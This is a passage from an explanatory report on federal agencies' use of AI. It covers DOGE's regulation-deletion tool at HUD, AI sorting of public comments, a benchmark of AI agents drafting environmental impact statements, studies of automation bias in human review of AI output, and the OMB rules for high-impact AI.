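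The model's main question, whether a statute requires a given provision, is too narrow. Congress often sets a goal and leaves the agency to decide how to meet it. If a statute requires fair treatment of mortgage applicants, HUD might give lenders 30 days to answer a complaint. The statute doesn't require that deadline, but it may well allow it, and applicants may depend on it. The model would be correct to answer "no", but that answer would still make the deadline a candidate for deletion.

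Some of DOGE's other criteria need evidence that a regulation's text doesn't contain. The model had to flag rules whose costs to private parties "appear to outweigh public benefits" and rules that burden small businesses too heavily. At the time, DOGE promised only a "basic" estimate of economic impact, with a more complex one to follow in about a month.

DOGE promised that HUD's staff would make all the decisions, but it called deletion "the default case" and made it much easier to accept than to reject. Reviewers who agreed to delete a section had nothing more to decide about it, but to keep one they had to write three or four sentences on why it was essential. Deleting a section that the model would have kept took only one sentence of explanation. If the tool marked 500 sections for deletion and a reviewer needed 15 minutes to research and defend each, saving them all would take more than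 three working weeks. HUD's reviewers had more room to object than the VA employees who got 255 characters to defend a contract, but in both cases DOGE put the burden of proof on the people who knew the program.

The slides estimate how many hours a department's lawyers spend on each section of a regulation.

| Step | Lawyers alone | Lawyers with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Draft the proposal | 10 hours | 30 minutes |
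| Analyze and answer 100,000 or more comments | 10 hours | 12 minutes |
| Draft the final rule | 10 hours | 30 minutes |
| Total | 30 hours | 1 hour 12 minutes |

This is a saving of 96%, but DOGE advertised 93%. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* gives totals of 36 hours and 2.4 hours for legal and policy teams together. That is a saving of 93%, so DOGE's figure probably includes the policy staff's time.

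HUD used the tool on 1,083 sections in under two weeks, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, which draws on the Post's reporting. A person familiar with the records told FedScoop that neither those records nor the Federal Register, where agencies publish their rules, show whether HUD wrote or rescinded anything on the tool's advice. HUD's public list of AI uses doesn't include the tool. DOGE's slides also claimed that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had used it to write "100% of deregulations", as reported in Engadget's *DOGE is reportedly pushing an AI tool*. If so, the bureau may have published repeals based on its output, but DOGE made that claim while promoting the software.

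### Sorting public comments

Public comments on a proposed rule matter for their arguments, not their number. Fifty thousand copies of a form letter make one argument, while a single letter from a mechanic may show that a rule won't work. Software can recognize the copies, which saves a lot of reading and loses very little. Agencies were already using AI to categorize comments before Trump's return, as ProPublica points out, so the comments on some published rules have probably been sorted this way.

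DOGE planned to automate more of the process. Its software would sort hundreds of thousands of comments into groups of similar arguments within minutes. A department's lawyers would review the groups, merge some of them, and choose the arguments they believed should be in the final rule. The software would then draft the rule and email it to them. But an agency has to answer all significant objections, and a lawyer choosing from a list of summaries could leave out an awkward one without having read any of the comments that raised it.

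The North Dakota mechanic's letter might end up in a group about the cost and practicality of brake tests, with 900 letters that mostly complain about the price. If the summary mentions only the price, no official will know to phone the manufacturer. Before relying on the software, an agency could test for this by adding invented letters with specific, serious objections to a copy of an old set of comments and counting how many of the objections reach the officials.

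DOGE's estimate of the time saved depends on an implausible baseline of 10 hours per section. A lawyer reading 100,000 comments in that time would have about a third of a second for each. Even if the rule had 50 sections, the lawyer would have only 18 seconds per comment, with no time to write an answer. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that DOGE's assumptions about comments were "wildly incorrect", and that the work often took weeks even on rules the department was trying to finish quickly. The true saving in hours could therefore be larger than DOGE claimed. But the 12 minutes left for lawyers would only let them skim a list of arguments, and is much too short for investigating any of them.

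The Transportation Department plans to use AI more cautiously in handling complaints about airlines. The AI will categorize complaints and detect duplicates, and a person will review each automated decision, according to *New TMF investments* (Will, 2026). The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to agencies' computer systems, is giving the department $3.8 million for the project. The fund expects the department to identify trends in complaints up to 80% faster.

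### Finding out which rules AI wrote

Dooling has since written a paper on AI in rulemaking. According to its abstract, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), agencies are already using AI to write regulations but don't acknowledge it in specific rulemakings. AI-generated text can also pass undetected, so people who want to challenge a rule over the use of AI may not know which one to challenge. The TRAX lawsuit revealed AI reports about three proposals only after the company had sued over a suspicious error, and a well-written preamble may contain no such clue.

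An agency could solve much of this by stating in each preamble which parts AI drafted, how it sorted the comments and who read them. But disclosure wouldn't improve the agency's reasons. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), the economist James Broughel, who has worked at free-market think tanks, warns that unless agencies' incentives change, AI may give them better-looking justifications rather than better decisions. That risk applies to writing new rules as much as to repealing old ones.

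### What an impact statement contains

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their projects, and of private projects that need their approval, before making a decision. If the effects are likely to be significant, the agency prepares an *environmental impact statement*. The agency can use a shorter *environmental assessment* to establish that the effects aren't likely to be significant.

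An impact statement explains why the project is needed and compares it with alternatives, including doing nothing. It describes the current state of the land, water, wildlife and communities nearby, predicts how the project would affect them, and explains how the agency could reduce the harm. A single statement may need a biologist to survey wildlife, a hydrologist to model groundwater, an archaeologist to look for historic sites and a lawyer to check that it complies with the law.

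Agency staff, or contractors working under their direction, have written most environmental impact statements. Many agencies now have or are developing procedures for reviewing documents that a project's sponsor has prepared. A mining company has an interest in finding that its mine will do little harm, so an agency that accepts the company's draft needs specialists who can tell when the company has left something out.

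### DraftNEPABench

The Energy Department's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has a program called PermitAI that builds AI tools for environmental reviews. With OpenAI, it tested how well AI agents could draft parts of an impact statement. The resulting paper, *DraftNEPABench*, which Acharya, Lakha and colleagues presented in May 2026, describes 102 test cases from 19 agencies.

Nineteen experts who had drafted impact statements created the cases from published statements. For each case, an expert chose a section, listed the documents it drew on, and wrote instructions on what the new draft should contain. In one case, the draft had to contain five paragraphs on land use and scenery at Los Alamos National Laboratory, including what the public can see of the site and how brightly it is lit at night. The original sections averaged 1,266 words and six references.

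The researchers tested three commercial agents built mainly for writing software. These agents can open files, search the web and revise their own work. Three language models scored every draft from 1 to 5 using the experts' criteria for accuracy, clarity, structure and references. A score of 3 meant the draft was partially correct, and a 5 meant it was complete and fully correct. Experts then graded drafts for 25 of the cases.

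| Agent and model | Overall, AI judges | Accuracy, AI judges | Overall, experts | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.75 | 3.47 | 4.10 | 12 minutes |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5 | 3.27 | 2.92 | 3.19 | 8 minutes |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.90 | 2.62 | 3.43 | 14 minutes |

The experts' scores somewhat overstate the agents' usual performance, because each agent wrote five drafts per case and the experts saw only the one that the AI judges had rated highest. The experts mostly graded cases they had written themselves, though outside experts who checked 33 drafts broadly agreed with them and were stricter about accuracy. All three companies have released newer models since the tests, so current agents may do better.

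The experts found that the agents wrote clearly but often made factual mistakes. Gemini CLI put data in the wrong place, cited sources inaccurately and used phrases that could describe any project. Some of Codex CLI's drafts needed so much revision that writing the section without AI would have been quicker. Claude Code's best drafts were as good as the published text or better, but they contained occasional data errors and tended to be wordy, which is a problem because NEPA documents have length limits.

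Acharya and colleagues timed the agents but didn't report how long experts took with and without them. OpenAI (2026) announced that the experts saw potential to save one to five hours per subsection, or up to roughly 15% of drafting time. If the five hours correspond to the 15%, a subsection takes about 33 hours to draft without an agent and 28 with one. OpenAI sells one of the agents in the test, so it had no reason to understate the saving. Even so, 15% is far below the 80% to 90% that the Transportation Department's presenter promised for regulations. If drafting takes up 40% of a specialist's week, a 15% saving frees 6% of the week, so an agency would need about 17 such specialists to free up the equivalent of one post.

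### Describing a survey and judging an effect

The agents had a large advantage because an expert had already decided which documents mattered and what the section should cover, which is a big part of the job in a real review. OpenAI acknowledges that the test used well-specified tasks and did not capture the ambiguity of real decisions. It also warns that models may not point out that source documents are incomplete or out of date unless told to.

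A hypothetical road would cross a forest with a few shallow pools. A contractor surveys the site in August and reports no salamanders. An AI agent that reads the report can write an accurate, well-cited paragraph stating that the survey found none. A biologist knows that the local species breeds in those pools in early spring and spends the summer underground, so she sends someone back in March, who finds hundreds.

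The agent's paragraph could earn full marks for accuracy on a test based on the August report. The biologist's role is to judge whether the evidence answers the question, and then how much the road would matter, rather than to draft better than the agent. Losing one pool out of forty might barely affect the population, but losing the only pool that holds water until the young can leave might wipe it out. Telling these cases apart requires knowledge of the species and the site.

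The benchmark's results partly reflect this. Experts found the agents more reliable on simpler descriptions of existing conditions, such as air quality, than on sections that required combining data or analytical judgement. But the agents' average scores were no lower on cases that experts had rated harder for people to write. Acharya and colleagues suggest that those cases may have given the agents clearer constraints and more context. A specialist who supplies that context has already done much of the difficult thinking.

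A language model can still help her with the judgement. PermitAI's SearchNEPA tool lets reviewers use plain language to search more than 140,000 documents from over 50 years of reviews, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *PermitAI Public-Private Partnership Speeds Environmental Review Drafting Tasks* (2026). If an agency studied salamanders in a neighboring valley in 1994, she could find that study in minutes and see whether its predictions came true.

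### The case for faster reviews

Environmental reviews often take years, and people go without the planned power line or water system in the meantime. Delay can also harm the environment, for example by keeping an old coal plant open while a cleaner replacement waits for approval. OpenAI expects AI to help cut the average time to approve infrastructure from months to weeks.

The largest official estimate of savings is for the Agriculture Department. The Technology Modernization Fund is giving it $10 million to combine ten environmental review systems into one and to use AI to identify applications that qualify for the fastest review. Will reported on October 2, 2026, that the fund expects this to save 1.8 million hours of work a year, the work of about 865 full-time employees. If an hour of work costs $50, the savings would be worth $90 million a year and would cover the $10 million in about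 six weeks. The department would also process about 78% of fast-track applications in "near real time", instead of weeks or months.

The project is worth its cost even if it saves only a quarter of the forecast amount. Some of the saving would presumably come from merging ten systems, which doesn't require AI. The AI's job is riskier, because it decides which projects get the fast review. Sending a simple repair to the slow track by mistake would delay the applicant by some weeks, but a biologist may never see the forest road if the AI wrongly puts it on the fast track. Will's article mentions human review of every automated decision for the fund's projects at the State and Transportation Departments, but not for this one. The Agriculture Department could have specialists check a random sample of the fast-track cases, and every case near a wetland or a protected species.

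### The Interior Department's shorter reviews and smaller staff

The Interior Department, which manages most federal land, has already made some reviews much shorter by changing its procedures. Under its rules for national emergencies, it can finish an environmental assessment in 14 days without asking for public comment, and a full impact statement in about 28 days. In May 2025 it announced that it would use the 14-day process for the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah, whose review would typically have taken a year, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker*. AI agents that save 15% of drafting time would shorten a review by far less.

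In February 2026 the department also made permanent most of the looser review rules it had introduced in July 2025. Karen Budd-Falen, its associate deputy secretary, said NEPA should inform decisions and not be "a regulatory maze that delays them for years" (E&E News' *Interior claws back NEPA regs*). The new rules still require public comment when an agency begins an impact statement. But the department's Bureau of Land Management has stopped seeking comment on certain draft statements, ending a 46-year practice, according to Georgetown Law's *The Two Speeds of NEPA Review at Burgum’s DOI*.

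People can suggest at the start what the agency should study, but they need to see a draft to point out its mistakes. A retired biologist who read the draft on the forest road, for example, might write in to say that August is the wrong month to look for salamanders. If no outsiders see the draft, the department's own staff have to catch such mistakes.

The Interior Department lost more than 6,000 employees in 2025 and another 7,400 in the first two months of 2026, according to FedScoop's *Interior Department finding momentum with modernization*, which cites Office of Personnel Management data. The figure for those two months is higher than the one for all of 2025, so it needs confirming. The totals also don't show how many of those who left were biologists, hydrologists or archaeologists, which matters more for the quality of environmental reviews than the overall loss.

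The Interior Department lists more than 200 uses of AI. One removes blank pages from files for lawsuits, and another finds documents relevant to a request and has "reduced manual labor cost". These are sensible ways to save clerical time, but they don't do a field biologist's work. The department also has little idea how much its technology saves overall. Andrea Brandon, a senior official in charge of its budget and purchasing, said of measuring results with performance indicators, "I don't know that anywhere is quite there yet."

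## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Agencies usually respond to objections about an AI system by saying that an employee reviews its output. VA said this about its contract tool and its disability claims, and DOGE said the same about the regulations it wanted HUD to repeal. White House rules also require human oversight of high-impact AI. How much protection human review offers depends on how often reviewers notice a wrong output.

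*Automation bias*, or trusting a machine too readily, takes two forms. A claims examiner may approve a denial the software recommended despite contrary evidence in the file, or overlook a missing record because the software raised no alert. Reviewers also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct output.

### Findings from older systems

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies from around the world. Some only restrict decisions made entirely by software, so an agency can comply by having an employee approve everything. Others let employees depart from the software's advice. The most demanding call for "meaningful" oversight, but none of them defines the term.

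Green concluded that people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies require. Police in London, for example, judged three times as many live facial recognition matches to be correct as actually were. American judges did overrule software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, but frequently to detain people it recommended releasing. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

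He argued that promising human review is itself harmful because it reassures the public about a faulty system and shifts blame from the leaders who chose it to front-line employees. In the invented case of Dana Reyes, an examiner with forty files waiting could be blamed for a wrong denial, although she chose neither the software nor the workload.

Human reviewers sometimes catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined child-welfare screening with mistaken risk scores, and Green acknowledges that staff overrode many of the errors. In experiments on predictions about teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence, participants followed an algorithm no more than they followed a human expert. They were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance, from either source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Reviewers may therefore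 catch random mistakes but miss those that match their prejudices.

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pooled 106 experiments measuring people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people chose between set options, as an examiner does when granting or denying a claim.

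In one task, people sorting photographs of birds got 81% right alone, the AI got 73%, and together they got 90%. In another, people spotting fake hotel reviews got 55% right alone, the AI got 73%, and together they got 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

This is a problem for an agency that wants to replace most of its examiners with software and keep a few as reviewers. The case for replacing examiners is strongest where the software outperforms them, but reviewers are also more likely to make the results worse in those decisions. Review helps most where examiners outperform the software, and the agency has less reason to replace them there.

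### Experiments with language models

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment similar to the work of a benefits office. The participants were 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for food stamps and other programs. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the food stamp rules. A randomly chosen 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion for each question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance to control how many were wrong.

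| Accuracy of the suggestions | Caseworkers' average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even mediocre suggestions from the chatbot helped on average, but wrong ones greatly reduced accuracy. On questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, those working without the chatbot got 38% right, and a wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 percentage points. On easy questions, accuracy fell from 75% to about 30%, although there were only four such questions.

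The caseworkers couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and how often they agreed with the chatbot didn't change significantly with its quality.

A federal examiner would probably do better than the caseworkers in the experiment. The caseworkers had to answer without looking anything up, and they help clients with a dozen or more programs, while government eligibility staff know food stamps better. About 37% of the caseworkers also failed an attention check, but Gosciak and colleagues kept them in the main results because caseworkers' attention is stretched in their real jobs too.

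Doctors have taken part in more of these experiments than officials have. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions about medical cases with 70.8% accuracy without a language model and 82.6% with one. The model cited sources, and the physicians rated whether each source supported its answer. With a supporting source, they adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%. But they resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%.

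A citation can therefore mislead a conscientious reviewer. If software proposes denying Reyes's claim and cites her doctor's letter, an examiner who opens the letter will see that it does give the later date. To find the mistake, the examiner has to compare the letter with the workshop records or phone the doctor.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their meta-analysis for generative AI, which includes language models. They used 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The table gives differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how widely results are spread. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

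| People with AI, compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people or AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

Language models have therefore not changed the basic pattern. The 2026 figures need some caution because AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a measurement of the AI alone. Results also varied widely between experiments, so an agency can learn little about its own claims from an average.

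*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues that tested AI as a first and as a second opinion for doctors. Both arrangements improved diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but doctors working with the AI didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

*AutoAnalysis* found that people and AI did better together when they divided the work. This result is promising, but it is only a correlation, so it needs a direct test. At VA, software could collect the records while a rater judged the evidence, instead of both producing a complete decision and the rater choosing between the two.

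### How much experience helps

The clearest experiment on whether experience helps reviewers catch AI errors used X-rays rather than benefit claims. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the first 10 suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table gives the share of mammograms that radiologists rated correctly.

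| Radiologists | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did almost equally well when the software was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists still followed many of its suggestions, but they rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as beginners did. An agency that judged its reviewers by their ordinary results could miss how much they differ when the software is wrong.

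Specialists can do much better than this. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which pathologists examined cases with and without an AI model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 observations met the strict definition of harm from adopting its mistake. But the pathologists examined the evidence themselves, which a rater working from a summary may not do.

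Doctors in everyday practice may also form their own judgements when given AI material. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some doctors received a chatbot's material on their patients before a consultation. The researchers couldn't reliably tell these doctors' notes from those of doctors who hadn't received it, which suggests that the doctors who had it weren't copying it. The doctors met each patient, whereas most VA raters judge people they never see.

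In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of child-welfare caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded middling scores but paid attention to extreme ones. That seems sensible if the extreme scores are reliable, but it means that a data error that produces an extreme score will get more weight than one that produces an average score.

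### When people are the weaker part of the system

Human adjudicators also make many errors and disagree with each other. In asylum and immigration cases, *Man and machine* (2026) reports "extreme variations among judges despite random case assignment". Random assignment gives each judge a similar mix of cases over time, so large differences in results must come mostly from the judges. US immigration judges work for the Justice Department, so this is a problem within the federal government.

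Suppose one judge grants asylum in 70% of her cases and a colleague with similar cases grants it in 20%. The two judges would disagree on at least half of the cases if they both decided them all. If each case has one right answer, they must be wrong at least a quarter of the time on average. Software that got 10% of these cases wrong would be a large improvement, even if its mistakes looked strange to a person.

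Courts also make mistakes in routine work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had ruled for the creditor because the debtor never responded. The audit found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused judgment. Another 10% had inconsistencies that required a smaller award, and 32% had errors that someone should have corrected before judgment. The debtors, like many of the people accused by MiDAS, hadn't replied and so hadn't pointed out the mistakes.

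The researchers then worked with judges and court attorneys on a language model tool that checks each file against a fixed list of legal requirements and cites the relevant pages. For requirements that involve a long search through documents, the tool reduced reviewers' errors by up to 62% and their time by up to 34%. The citations helped partly because reviewers were checking specific things, such as whether a required document was in the file. Citations are less useful when the document is there but wrong, as with the letter from Reyes's doctor.

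Reviewers can also make a good system's results worse. In the food stamp experiment, caseworkers who saw suggestions that were 96% to 100% correct got only 76% of the questions right. They would have done much better by accepting every suggestion. On hard questions, they scored only 65% even when the chatbot made no mistakes.

This is a serious argument for letting software decide alone, but it holds only if the agency knows the software is that accurate on the agency's own cases, including the unusual ones. Gosciak and colleagues knew because two specialists had verified each answer in advance. The real chatbot they modeled their experiment on got 85% of the multiple-choice questions right, and 76% of a smaller sample of open-ended questions, which are closer to what clients ask.

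### What adequate review would cost

Suppose software makes 500,000 decisions a year, about as many as the trucking regulator's inspections, and each decision takes 10 minutes to review. Reviewing them all would take about 83,300 hours. If each employee has 1,500 hours a year for this work, the agency would need 56 reviewers. With only 10, they could spend an average of 1.8 minutes on each case.

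Suppose also that 5% of the decisions, or 25,000, are wrong. Assume that reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the cases they read if they have 10 minutes per case, and 20% if they have 1.8 minutes, and that they wrongly change 1% of the correct decisions they read. The last column shows what happens if 10 reviewers read a random 90,000 cases for 10 minutes each and leave the rest unread.

| | 56 reviewers, all cases | 10 reviewers, all cases | 10 reviewers, 90,000 cases |
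|---|---|---|---|
| Time per case reviewed | 10 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Errors caught | 20,000 | 5,000 | 3,600 |
| Errors left | 5,000 | 20,000 | 21,400 |
| New errors by reviewers | 4,750 | 4,750 | 855 |
| Total errors | 9,750 | 24,750 | 22,255 |

Ten reviewers who skim every case leave the agency with only 250 fewer errors than it would have with no review, or one fewer for every 60 hours of labor. They reduce errors more by reading fewer cases carefully, and could reduce them further by choosing the cases most likely to be wrong. But the agency could then no longer claim that a person reviews every decision. The comparison assumes that hurried reviewers wrongly change as many decisions as careful ones. If hurried reviewers approve nearly everything, they will add fewer errors but also catch fewer.

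In general, let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *k* the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and *w* the share of correct decisions that they wrongly change. Review reduces errors only if

*k* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*)

If the software gets 5% of decisions wrong, a reviewer improves on it only when *k* is more than 19 times *w*. If it gets 1% wrong, *k* has to be more than 99 times *w*, so a reviewer must be more careful to improve on more accurate software.

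Hiring the other 46 reviewers would prevent 15,000 errors. If each reviewer costs $120,000 a year, preventing an error costs $368, far less than most claimants would lose if they were wrongly refused benefits for a year. The reviewers' salaries would also reduce the saving from replacing staff with AI.

### Conditions for real review

A reviewer needs enough time to open the original documents. Ten minutes is more than enough for a one-page form but far too little for a file of several thousand pages. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* cites earlier studies in which complex tasks and time pressure may also have made people defer more. An agency could set review times by type of case and reduce quotas when a file takes longer.

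A reviewer also needs authority to reach a different result from the system's. Even a modest hurdle, such as the manager's approval that a contractor proposed in Michigan, may discourage her from doing so. Call workers at a child-welfare hotline showed a slight tendency to follow mistaken risk scores when they needed a supervisor's approval to close a report without an investigation.

Agencies also shouldn't discourage reviewers from disagreeing with the AI. In Medicare's pilot, disagreeing costs the clinician's employer money, and at HUD it meant extra writing for reviewers. An agency could require the same short explanation for either choice and count the time spent on it toward the reviewer's quota. People who have to answer for their decisions show less automation bias, so recording who reviewed a case and the reasons for their decision could help.

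The agency then has to measure whether review works. A useful first measure is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. A rate close to zero suggests that nobody is really checking, unless the software is nearly perfect. DOGE seems to have had a rate that low with the humanities grants.

A higher rate of changed decisions isn't necessarily better. Suppose two offices use the software from the earlier calculation and each changes 4% of its decisions, or 20,000. In one office, every change corrects an error, leaving 5,000 errors. The other corrects 5,000 errors but makes 15,000 correct decisions wrong, and ends up with 35,000 errors, more than it would have had without reviewers. Green criticizes European guidance that treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the software too often. He argues that if staff must keep overruling a system, the agency should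 improve it or stop using it.

To tell the two offices apart, an agency could slip files with known mistakes into the reviewers' normal work and count how many they catch. It would have to remove these files before anyone acted on them. Senior adjudicators could also recheck a random sample of overrides without knowing which answer came from the software. Together, these tests would let the agency estimate *k* and *w* for its own staff and cases.

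Green wants agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system, and to submit that evidence for public review. This standard is demanding, but public services can run proper trials. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomized whether child protection workers received support from an algorithm, with a sample of 4,681. A federal agency could similarly give examiners the software's recommendation on some claims but not others, then have specialists judge the results.

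### How staff cuts weaken review

Staff cuts leave the remaining reviewers with less time per file, but the loss of experience may do more lasting damage. On Dratsch's figures, if beginners replaced very experienced radiologists, the share of wrong AI suggestions that led to a wrong rating would rise from about 55% to 80%. The pattern may not be exactly the same for claims examiners, but they also rely on having seen many files. An examiner who has handled hundreds of hearing-loss claims is more likely to find it odd that a mechanic's symptoms supposedly began only after she left the Army.

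Examiners get this experience by working through files themselves. Shorey (2025), in *AI and Government Workers*, reports that AI tools can erode institutional knowledge in state and local agencies, and Green cites research in which automating part of a job weakened people's skills. A new examiner who only approves finished recommendations may never learn to build a case from incomplete records. VA is hiring almost no examiners, so few people are learning the job. The experienced examiners who remain could hide the problem for some years.

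Software may not fill this gap, because it can be weakest at work that requires experience. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) tested language models on child-welfare cases and found that the models missed developments that require judgement grounded in social-work training. Practitioners would have wanted help in those areas.

An agency without experienced staff would also struggle to measure how well its reviewers were doing. It needs people who know the correct decision in a case with a planted error and can judge whether an override was justified. If those people have left, the override rate may fall because nobody notices the mistakes, and managers could easily conclude that the software has improved.

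## The White House rules for high-impact AI and the public inventories

The main rules that require federal agencies to test their AI are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on April 3, 2025. Much of the memo urges agencies to adopt AI faster. Its main safeguards, including human oversight, apply only to AI that an agency classifies as *high-impact*. Intelligence agencies and national security systems are exempt from these safeguards.

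### Which uses count as high-impact

AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights, privacy, health, safety, and access to government programs and services. Effects on both individuals and companies count. A use of AI can be high-impact even if an employee oversees it.

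OMB lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact. One covers AI used to judge applications for federal benefits, detect fraud or decide penalties, so software that recommended denying Dana Reyes's claim would be presumed high-impact. Another covers AI used to allocate care under public insurance or control health-insurance costs, which seems to include the screening software in Medicare's pilot. Others cover immigration, policing and federal hiring.

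The list doesn't mention evaluating bids, canceling contracts and grants, or writing regulations. An agency can still classify these uses as high-impact under the general definition. If it doesn't, it need not explain why in writing, because OMB requires that only for uses on the list.

OMB's definition of AI also excludes systems "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules". MiDAS and Robodebt both ran on such rules, so none of these safeguards would apply if a federal agency built either system today. The exclusion probably also covers VA's software for survivors' claims, because it approves payments by applying fixed rules.

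### The seven minimum practices

For each high-impact use, an agency must follow seven practices.

| Practice | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Testing before use | Test the system against realistic outcomes and plan how to reduce the risks |
| Impact assessment | Document the purpose, expected benefits, data, costs and effects on people's rights |
| Monitoring | Keep testing the system and have people periodically look for harm, where feasible |
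| Training | Train and assess the employees who act on the output |
| Human oversight | Provide oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases", and a fail-safe where practicable |
| Appeal | Give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate |
| Feedback | Let users and the public comment, where appropriate |

The impact assessment could be the best test of the case for replacing staff. It must compare the expected benefits with the agency's existing process and estimate any savings. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. But OMB sets no maximum error rate, and the official can sign even if the reviewer objects.

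Human oversight is the vaguest of the seven requirements. OMB doesn't require a minimum time per file, authority for reviewers to overrule the software, or evidence that they catch mistakes, all of which affect how well review works. An agency could collect that evidence through its monitoring but doesn't have to.

### Waivers, pilots and publication

Each agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the seven practices for a particular system. The officer must find, in writing, that following the practice would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer can't delegate this decision, must report it to OMB within 30 days and must recertify the waiver every year. Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

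Agencies must publish a summary of each waiver and of each decision that a presumed high-impact use is not high-impact, as far as law and policy allow. They also publish compliance plans and an annual inventory of their AI uses. M-25-21 doesn't require them to publish test results or impact assessments, which would reveal much more about whether a system works.

OMB gave agencies 365 days, until April 3, 2026, to follow the practices for each high-impact system or stop using it.

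### What changed from the 2024 rules

M-25-21 replaced a memo that OMB issued under President Biden in March 2024. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* stresses how much of the earlier policy survived. The old memo had separate categories for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety, but it already used the "principal basis" test and required testing, impact assessments, monitoring and training.

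M-25-21 dropped several protections for individuals. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* had required agencies to notify people when the use of AI led to an adverse decision about them and, where practicable, to let them opt out and have a human handle their case. It had also required agencies to test whether a system performed significantly worse for some demographic groups. M-25-21 has only a general requirement to assess effects on civil rights.

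Without notice, Reyes could still appeal her denial, but she might not know that software had proposed it or think to ask which documents the software had relied on. The opt-out also gave agencies a reason to keep employees who could do the work by hand, so dropping it saves money for an administration that wants a smaller workforce.

Some of the changes weaken the checks inside agencies. The 2024 memo required training to combat automation bias and a human review of each system at least once a year, with new tests. M-25-21 doesn't mention automation bias and requires only "periodic" review. Previously, only the chief AI officer could decide that a presumed use fell outside the strict rules, and had to document a risk assessment and report the decision to OMB within 30 days. Now another "appropriate agency official" can make that decision and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB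 sees the explanation only if it asks.

### What vendors must agree to

OMB issued a companion memo on purchasing the same day, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). It applies to contracts from solicitations issued at least 180 days later, and to older contracts renewed after that 180-day mark.

These contracts must let the agency test the AI regularly. When the agency runs its own tests, it must use data it has defined itself, and the vendor must provide enough access and time. OMB recommends not sharing the test data with the vendor. The agency can let the vendor run the tests instead, but it must monitor them closely and get detailed results. FEMA couldn't require tests of its disaster-planning tool after buying it, but a new contract would now have to include terms for testing. Contracts must also prohibit vendors from using an agency's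 nonpublic data to train commercial AI without the agency's consent. For high-impact uses, contracts must ensure compliance with the seven practices.

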